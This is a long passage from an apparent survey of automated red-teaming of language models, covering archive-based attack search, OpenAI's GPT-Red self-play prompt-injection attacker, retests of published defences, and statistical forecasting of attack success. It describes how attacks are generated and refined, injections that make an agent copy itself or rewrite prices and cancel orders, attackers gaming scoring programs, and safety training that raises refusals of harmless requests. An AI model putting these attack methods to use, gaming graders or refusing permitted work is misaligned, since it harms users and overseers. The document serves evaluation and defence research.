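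A red team could first fill the archive against an easier model, as in a target curriculum. Samvelyan and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that the choice of model matters. Only 1 percent of the attacks found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 7B within four tries, while 64 percent of those found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral. Even a few attacks that transfer could be enough to start with, since the algorithm can rewrite them for other cells.

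### Misleading labels and judging errors

An archive can look varied when its attacks have different labels but are nearly the same. Rainbow Teaming stores each attack in the cell that the rewriting model was prompted to fill, without checking that the attack belongs there. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that rejects similarly worded attacks, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but many cells held near-copies of the same attack, and a measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter compares each attack only with the one it came from, and it can't detect a reused strategy if the wording is different.

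Wang, Xue and colleagues had a language model classify the style of each attack, then repeated the classification with a different model. Their method's quality-diversity scores fell by 2 to 10 percent, but it remained the best of the three trained methods they rechecked. *T-MAP* (2026), which searches for attacks on software agents, also counts the different sequences of actions that successful attacks cause. This count is harder to inflate by rewording attacks, because it depends on what the agent did.

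Archives also tend to collect judging errors, because they keep the highest-scoring attack in each cell. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failed attacks as successes. After 200 failed attacks in one cell, the chance that the judge has counted at least one as a success is 87 percent. If that attack has the maximum score, no real success can replace it.

When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their comparison judge with scores from Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, the scores soon reached the maximum and the archive almost stopped changing. Llama Guard classified more of the stored attacks as successes than before, but GPT-4 classified fewer, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes.

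Independent judges can disagree widely about the same archive. Samvelyan and colleagues tested 1,000 attacks on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. In a separate cybersecurity test, the search's automated judge passed every stored attack, but human experts passed between 80 and 94 percent.

### Retraining the defender

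Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 attacks from 12 archives. The success rate of 300 attacks from three other archives then fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. These 300 attacks came from the same kind of search against the same original model, so they probably resembled the training examples. A new search against the retrained model filled 39 percent of the cells with successful attacks.

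The training therefore protected the target, but much less than the 0.3 percent figure implies. It also gave some protection against a different method, PAIR, whose success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14 percent to zero. The new search is the best evidence here that an archive can help an attacker recover after a target has learned to stop almost all of its known attacks. But the rewriting model was ten times the size of the target, and an attacker with a weaker one might not have recovered.

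Llama 2's scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but those tests don't measure whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this after training two Llama models on the prompts that were hardest for them. Attack success fell from 11.5 and 20.1 percent to between 1 and 3 percent, but refusals of such requests rose from 14–22 percent to 74–94 percent. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced those refusals to 30–72 percent but raised attack success by 2 to 6 percentage points.

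Some evidence suggests that varied training examples help. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model, each trained on one of three collections of the model's own harmful responses. Jailbreak success fell from 75 percent to 24 percent with the most varied collection, and to 36 and 41 percent with the others. These collections didn't come from a grid, so the result doesn't show that archives are the best way to get variety. A more direct test would train one defender on an archive and another on the same number of attacks from an ordinary search, then run new searches against both.

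Retraining also makes stored scores outdated. An attack recorded at 0.9 may no longer work, but it will still keep out a new attack that scores 0.5. The red team therefore has to retest the whole archive before continuing, which takes 100 queries for Rainbow Teaming's grid and more than 10,000 for RainbowPlus's largest collection. Attacks that no longer work may still be worth keeping to rewrite, since the Go researchers broke improved versions of KataGo by adapting older attackers.

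## GPT-Red and training against many defenders

A developer can start with a strong attacker instead of helping a weak one catch up with its targets. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming model announced in July 2026. The company built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it mainly to write prompt injections. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model. According to the project's research paper, *GPT-Red*, this makes it the largest safety training run ever documented.

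OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the trained model with GPT-Red. It had already used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models.

### How OpenAI kept the attacker competitive

The design combines six ingredients, most of which address a cause of stalling:

- GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5, so it never faced a newer generation than its own.
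- It could try attacks on a defender repeatedly before submitting one.
- After each try, it received detailed feedback, often including how likely the defender had been to write each part of its response.
- It practised on a wide range of tasks.
- It faced a population of defenders instead of only one.
- It had far more training compute than earlier attackers.

Starting from GPT-5.5 probably gave the attacker many early successes, judging by how untrained attackers did against equally capable targets in the 600-pair study. That study tested jailbreaks, though, so it is only a rough guide to prompt injection.

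The researchers made most of the tasks by adapting ones they already used to train ordinary models. They interrupt an agent while it is reading a web page, an email, a file or the output of another program, and let GPT-Red edit part of it. They can therefore also adapt new agent training tasks to train GPT-Red. Some versions require GPT-Red to put its attack in an image.

GPT-Red can change only what an outsider could realistically change, usually one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It can't rewrite the user's request or the agent's own configuration.

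### One round of self-play

GPT-Red and its defenders train together in a form of self-play. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Choose a task and a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go and what it must achieve, such as leaking a simulated secret key. Give the attacker some context, usually including the user's latest message.
3. Let the attacker write attacks, test them on the defender and submit one. Discard the practice responses.
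4. Check that a real attacker could have carried out the submitted attack. If not, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Calculate a reward for each side.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

In a prompt-injection task, the attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task. Neither earns a reward if the defender ignores the attack but abandons the task, so the defender gains nothing by, for example, refusing to read email.

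The score for a jailbreak task depends on how close the response comes to a fully harmful answer, so partial successes count. The researchers reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it, because the answer would give an attacker nothing new.

Even with these checks, some attackers learned to exploit the scoring. In some tasks, a program decides whether the defender has broken a written rule. These attackers found ordinary requests that led the program to report a violation, even though a person might see nothing wrong with the defender's answer.

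### Learning within an attempt

Repeated testing lets the attacker learn from failures before an attempt counts toward its reward. To measure the benefit, the researchers gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries and had it either write independent attacks or test an attack and revise it after each response. Revision produced a higher success rate for the same number of queries, especially when the attacker had many.

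This experiment used direct prompt injections, which are chat messages meant to override the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injections are hidden in emails and web pages.

The probabilities in the feedback can help even when every attack fails. Suppose two attacks lead to the same refusal, but the defender gives the first word of that refusal a probability of 99.9 percent after the first attack and 80 percent after the second. The second attack may have come closer to working, but a judge that reads only the text would score the two refusals equally.

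GPT-Red receives the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-likelihoods, and uses them to guide its revisions during an attempt. The final reward for a prompt injection still depends on whether it succeeds. An outside attacker usually can't get such detailed information about a commercial model, so GPT-Red may find weaknesses that an equally skilled outsider would miss.

### Signs of cycling and narrowing

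The researchers studied the learning process in smaller runs on direct prompt injection. The attacker was an internal model without refusal training, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. The attack success rate fell when the defender learned to stop the current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another.

Dips and recoveries could also come from cycling. To check for cycling, the researchers tested attackers from different points in training against earlier and later defenders, much as coevolution researchers test every generation against every other. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. They also used more complex strategies, while the simplest ones appeared mainly at the start of training.

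These results are good evidence against cycling in that run. They are less informative about disengagement, because the attacker began as the larger model and could win from the start. All the opponents also came from the same run, so the comparison doesn't measure global progress.

Narrowing was a more persistent problem. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating that defender but did worse against others. It was also more likely to repeat one kind of attack, as attackers did in the smaller co-training studies.

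In preliminary experiments, attackers trained in self-play with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. Training against a larger population of defenders helped, particularly when different defenders resisted different kinds of attack. No single strategy then works on all of them, so the attacker has a reason to test each defender for its particular weaknesses.

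An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. Many of the attacks it found against one defender didn't transfer to the other eight, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted to individual defenders.

The experiment doesn't show how many different strategies the attacker used. Two attacks might rely on the same trick but differ in details that matter against a particular defender, especially after the attacker has revised each one many times. A stronger test would compare training against one defender with training against nine, using the same total compute, and classify the resulting attacks by how they work.

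OpenAI's test sets also show how easily attackers specialise. Three came from training runs in which the attacker had concentrated on a single class of attack. One attacker imitated the target's reasoning, another faked higher-priority instructions, and the third exploited ambiguous rules. OpenAI got variety partly by collecting attacks from different runs, which is more like evolving separate populations, as the Archive* method did with robots, than training one attacker that does everything.

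### Comparison with GPT-5.5 and people

According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the attacker found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios in a replica of a prompt-injection competition, compared with 13 percent for the competition's human entrants. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios or goals.

Much of that advantage seems to come from testing attacks before submitting them. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers caution that people may still invent scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

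GPT-Red also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 for the same number of calls to its testing tool. In some settings, though, it can write a program that tests many variants at once, so counting tool calls may miss some of the attacks it tries.

A second comparison gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten tasks in which they had to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. Both attackers could choose which task to try next and apply what they had learned from earlier ones. Over three runs each, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to succeed at harder ones.

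GPT-Red had started with GPT-5.5's weights, and the target, GPT-5.4 mini, was a smaller, older model. GPT-5.5 therefore stalled even though the target was not more capable, and GPT-Red's advantage appears to come from being trained specifically for attacks. Some of the advantage could also come from GPT-5.5 refusing more often to carry out the attacks. Ten tasks are too few to show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

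Attacks that GPT-Red practices in simulation can also work on a live system. OpenAI gave it a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After testing attacks there, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and cancel a customer's order.

### Tests of GPT-5.6

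OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, then tested it in several ways. The table converts all the results to attack success rates:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | None, after correcting one grading error |
| Attacks, datasets and an entire task domain withheld from training | From 11% to just under 50% |
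| Direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The hardest tests used attacks and tasks withheld from training. For one of them, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each type of task and excluded coding agents from this part of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, so it had learned something that applied beyond its training examples, but many attacks still worked.

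A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence of GPT-Red's effect than the comparison with GPT-5.1, in which the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers trained one group of defenders against a frozen attacker, another against a frozen attacker that could test its attacks, and a third against an attacker that learned through self-play. The third group became robust fastest and ended with the highest scores on attacks withheld from training.

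A model can become harder to attack by losing some of its abilities or rejecting more legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and that its robustness didn't come from rejecting legitimate requests.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models had average success rates of 3.77 percent against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. These rates are low, but an outside attacker with 4 billion parameters, trained on a target curriculum, succeeded in 18 percent of single attempts against Terra.

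The two tests used different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the models had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low rate in OpenAI's tests may be partly because they had learned to resist this particular attacker. TechRepublic says independent tests are still needed to show how well the results apply elsewhere.

### Whether stronger defenders help the next attacker

The researchers expect each more robust GPT model to give the next attacker a "better learning signal", but the disengagement seen in coevolution suggests the opposite.

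Training against a more robust defender can help or hinder an attacker, depending on how often the attacker already succeeds. When the training algorithm compares attempts within a group, the signal is strongest if about half of them succeed, so a more robust defender helps an attacker that nearly always wins and hinders one that rarely does.

GPT-5.1 was so vulnerable to attacks imitating its reasoning that an attacker could keep using them without learning much. Making the model more robust would at first have improved the attacker's training signal. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 0.05 percent of the time, so making that model more robust should weaken the signal.

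The latest results are closer to disengagement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Direct attacks on Astra succeeded 0.01 percent of the time. OpenAI has also stopped reporting two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too close to the maximum.

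A rough calculation shows how much repeated testing could help. The first column of results below gives OpenAI's success rates. The other two give the share of informative groups of 16, first if the attacker can make one query per attempt and then if it can make 50:

| Target and type of attack | Success per query | Informative groups, one query | Informative groups, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
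| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 0.05% | 0.8% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |

This assumes that queries succeed independently and that an attack that works once will work again when the attacker submits it. Real attacks are less reliable, and successes tend to cluster in a few tasks, so the last column is probably too high. Even so, an attacker that can test many attacks per attempt should keep getting a useful signal long after a single-query attacker has stopped learning.

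OpenAI can also include easier defenders. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect attacks in October 2026 and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80 percent. An attacker that rarely beats Astra could therefore practise on these models, if what it learns carries over to Astra. GPT-6 Luna's score is slightly below the 97.06 percent implied by the earlier figure for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the tests are comparable, a newer model isn't always a harder target.

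An attacker that has run out of successes on familiar goals might also find some by pursuing a new one. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red found injections that make an agent copy the attack into its own emails or files. OpenAI then made such copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training. The examples came from simulations with models based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

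None of this tests whether training against a more robust defender produces a better attacker. OpenAI tested Astra with its latest internal attackers but published no comparison between them and GPT-Red. OpenAI could test this by training two attackers from the same starting model with equal compute, one against defenders up to GPT-5.6 and the other against those defenders plus Astra. If OpenAI's expectation is right, the second attacker should do better against models that neither has seen.

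Astra was also more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol in an outside benchmark. Gray Swan, the maker of Shade, tested 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent against Astra. Astra had additional safeguards switched on, which may account for some of the difference. The set of attacks was also fixed, so the test didn't measure what future attackers could achieve by adapting to Astra.

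### Separating the ingredients

The experiments give much better support for some parts of GPT-Red's design than for others:

| Ingredient | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Starting from GPT-5.5 | No comparison with a weaker starting model |
| Repeated queries | A controlled comparison with independent attempts |
| Token likelihoods | No comparison with and without them |
| Many kinds of task | No comparison with a narrower set |
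| A population of defenders | Preliminary runs with one defender, without published figures |
| Attacker training | Comparisons with frozen attackers, including GPT-5.5 |
| Very large training compute | No comparison of full runs at different scales |

The missing comparison for GPT-5.5 matters most for weak attackers. GPT-Red avoids a large capability gap by starting with a frontier model, so its success doesn't show whether the rest of its method would help a much smaller model. The 4-billion-parameter attacker that learned to break Terra suggests that a frontier model isn't always necessary, but that attacker needed a suitable series of targets.

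Other researchers can't easily fill these gaps. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders can't use its attacking ability. The paper explains the general training method but doesn't give the exact compute, the list of defenders or the full set of training tasks. A smaller group could still test repeated queries, likelihoods and defender populations on open models, where it would have the same kinds of feedback.

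GPT-Red was also trained less on images, conversations over several turns, and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection. The researchers plan to expand all three. It is also usually restricted to one tool response or a small set of files, while a real attacker might control several web pages and spread an attack across them.

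## What a red team's failure to find attacks shows

A low attack success rate, such as GPT-5.6's against GPT-Red, can mean that the target is hard to break or that the attacker isn't good enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how easily researchers can mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. They retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

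### Twelve defences tested again

The original evaluations mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general search methods with little compute. Nasr and colleagues used attackers that revised their attacks based on the defended system's responses. One was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Another used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the stored attacks and a separate model grading each attempt from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries per case.

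| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | 100% |
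| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out attacks with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters out attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | 100% |
| MELON | Looks for actions that the agent repeats without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

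Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, and the rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching was as low as 1 percent. Part of the increase comes from giving the attacker more attempts. But when the MAP-Elites search succeeded, it usually did so early, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence.

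The attacker that learned to beat Data Sentinel made little progress at first, like the Go attacker. After it found a few attacks that partly worked, it improved quickly.

### What zero successes can establish

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A higher success rate would probably have produced at least one success, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate after n failures.

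If 1,000 attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, ten million similar attempts would produce 30,000 successes.

The bound holds only if the attempts are independent, and red teams' attempts often aren't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, amount to one trial. The 6,000 failed attempts to hijack the assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 would give a bound of 0.05 percent if they were independent, but people in such a challenge can learn from their failures and may repeat one another's ideas.

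Similar prompts cause the same problem. If a test set contains groups of m related prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If prompts come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts give as much information as about 526 independent ones. The upper bound therefore rises from 0.3 to roughly 0.6 percent.

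Even with independent attempts, the bound applies only to attacks generated in the same way. Suppose only one kind of attack works against a target, but it works every time, and the red team's attacker produces it once in a million attempts. A thousand failures in a row are almost certain. An attacker that used it half the time would succeed half the time. The bound of 0.3 percent is correct for the first attacker but does not apply to the second.

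One fixed attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini in Nasr and colleagues' 80 test cases, which gives an upper bound of just under 4 percent on that template's success rate in similar cases. But their adaptive search broke the same undefended model in 75 percent of cases. Training the attacker further can also change the result. A small attacker's success rate against GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 0 to 45.0 percent after a target curriculum.

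### Forecasting success with more attempts

If some attacks succeed, a red team can estimate how many more would succeed with a larger budget. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeatedly made random, superficial changes to 159 harmful requests and tried each version on the target. The share of requests that worked at least once within N attempts roughly followed a power law:

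−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the left-hand side, so a success rate of 50 percent after 1,000 attempts becomes about 71 percent after 10,000.

The researchers used results from the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

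The power law is surprising because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the power law to the mix of requests. Attacks on easy requests succeed early, while a small share of very hard requests keeps the overall success rate rising slowly. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law because Hughes and colleagues' attack worked on every request within its budget, so there was no such group of hard requests. Forecasts for large budgets therefore depend on the very hard requests, which a small test measures least well.

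Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this mixture by assuming that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fit holds only for the same attacker, target, judge and kind of request.

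A single beta distribution didn't fit the success rates in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), because many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. The researchers had to add a separate group with a success probability of exactly zero. But a request that works once in 10,000 attempts would also almost always fail 100 times in a row, so 100 failures don't show that a request will never work.

Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law did not hold for two small Qwen models, because the exponent kept rising as the number of attempts grew. Estimates from a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge, when used to predict the share of requests still unbroken at larger budgets of up to 10,000 attempts. When the exponent rises, a forecast from early attempts understates the attacker's later success. Hughes and colleagues'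 errors were in the same direction.

The choice of judge also greatly affected the measured rate of harmful responses. On the same responses, one judge classified 4.4 percent as harmful and another classified 0.3 percent. People who checked a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed with 14 percent of the first judge's "harmful" verdicts and 79 percent of the second's.

### Forecasting before any attack succeeds

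A power law can't be fitted to a success rate that stays at zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this problem by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. A model that refuses a request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour.
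2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 100,000 should then fail about 1.7 percent of the time, even if the test produced no failures.

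Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. That figure was 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

They also used the forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive attacker would find the riskier query on the same budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79 percent when the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

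The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold. Most measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by steering the model towards harmful answers.

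The forecasts can fail badly when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A straight line fitted to common prompts can't predict a failure that only a rare kind of prompt causes, just as 3/n can't account for a kind of attack that the attacker hardly ever writes.

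### Testing the attacker on a model with known flaws

A red team can test whether its attacker is too weak by running it on a model known to be unsafe. Scientists call this a positive control. If the attacker can't break that model either, its failure to break a new model is poor evidence that the new model is safe.

Kaur gives a way to calculate how much a failed campaign should count. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After a failed campaign, the odds that the target is unsafe are multiplied by

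(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

The table uses invented rates and starts from an even chance that the target is unsafe:

| Success against an unsafe model (q₁) | Success against a safe model (q₀) | Chance that the target is unsafe after one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 10% | 1% | 48% |

The attacker in the last row is so weak that its failure hardly changes the odds. The attacker in the middle row is strong, but it breaks safe and unsafe models almost equally often, perhaps because its judge counts trivial violations.

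According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their attackers break them. Older models can also work as controls. GPT-Red usually broke GPT-5.1, which makes its low success rate against GPT-5.6 better evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust.

However, a control model that is easy to attack isn't enough. The fixed template that never worked on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 30 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35 percent against Llama 3.3 70B. It would have passed a test on either of those models but still missed the weaknesses that the adaptive search found in GPT-5 Mini.

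Nasr and colleagues also ran each attack on the same models without the defences. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the seven added defences. A researcher who tested only the defended versions could have credited each defence with stopping an attack that the model already resisted without it.

Planting flaws gives the red team more control, because it can choose how hard they are to find. Schwarzer and Niekum used this approach to test forecasts instead of attackers. They told a model never to reveal a password and left the riskiest kind of prompt out of most test sets. They could then check whether the forecast missed a danger they knew was there. Training the model to make its failures easier to forecast partly fixed the problem, reducing the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60.

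A red team that plants 20 flaws in a control model and finds 15 has a direct estimate of its attacker's ability, but only for flaws of that kind. Natural weaknesses may be harder to find. The estimate will also be too high if the real target detects that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously than the control.

### More queries and human attackers

The simplest way to check a red team's failure to find attacks is to give the same attacker more queries. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, a single unaltered request succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6 percent of the time, while trying 10,000 altered versions of each request succeeded for 78 percent of requests. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate rose from 0 to 50 percent.

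If extra queries stop helping one attacker, the target may still be vulnerable to others. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. With up to 800 queries, it succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios it shared with a human red-teaming contest. The contest's more than 500 participants, who competed for $20,000 in prizes, collectively succeeded in all 29, including the roughly nine where the search failed.

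The comparison favours the humans, because many people could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent of them, and the search did better than the other two. Much of the humans' advantage may therefore have come from many people trying different ideas.

The average success rate of human submissions is a less reliable measure. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 percent of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 percent with it. Differences in who took part and how hard they tried are more likely to explain the gap than the filter helping attackers.

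Human red-teamers are no longer always stronger than automated ones. GPT-Red far outperformed the human entrants on scenarios from an earlier contest, but developers still pay for such contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan opened one for indirect prompt injection in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

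Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, skilled entrants could usually break even the most robust models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. If nobody wins a contest, it could be because too few skilled people entered. Organisers could check by including an older model that earlier entrants had broken.
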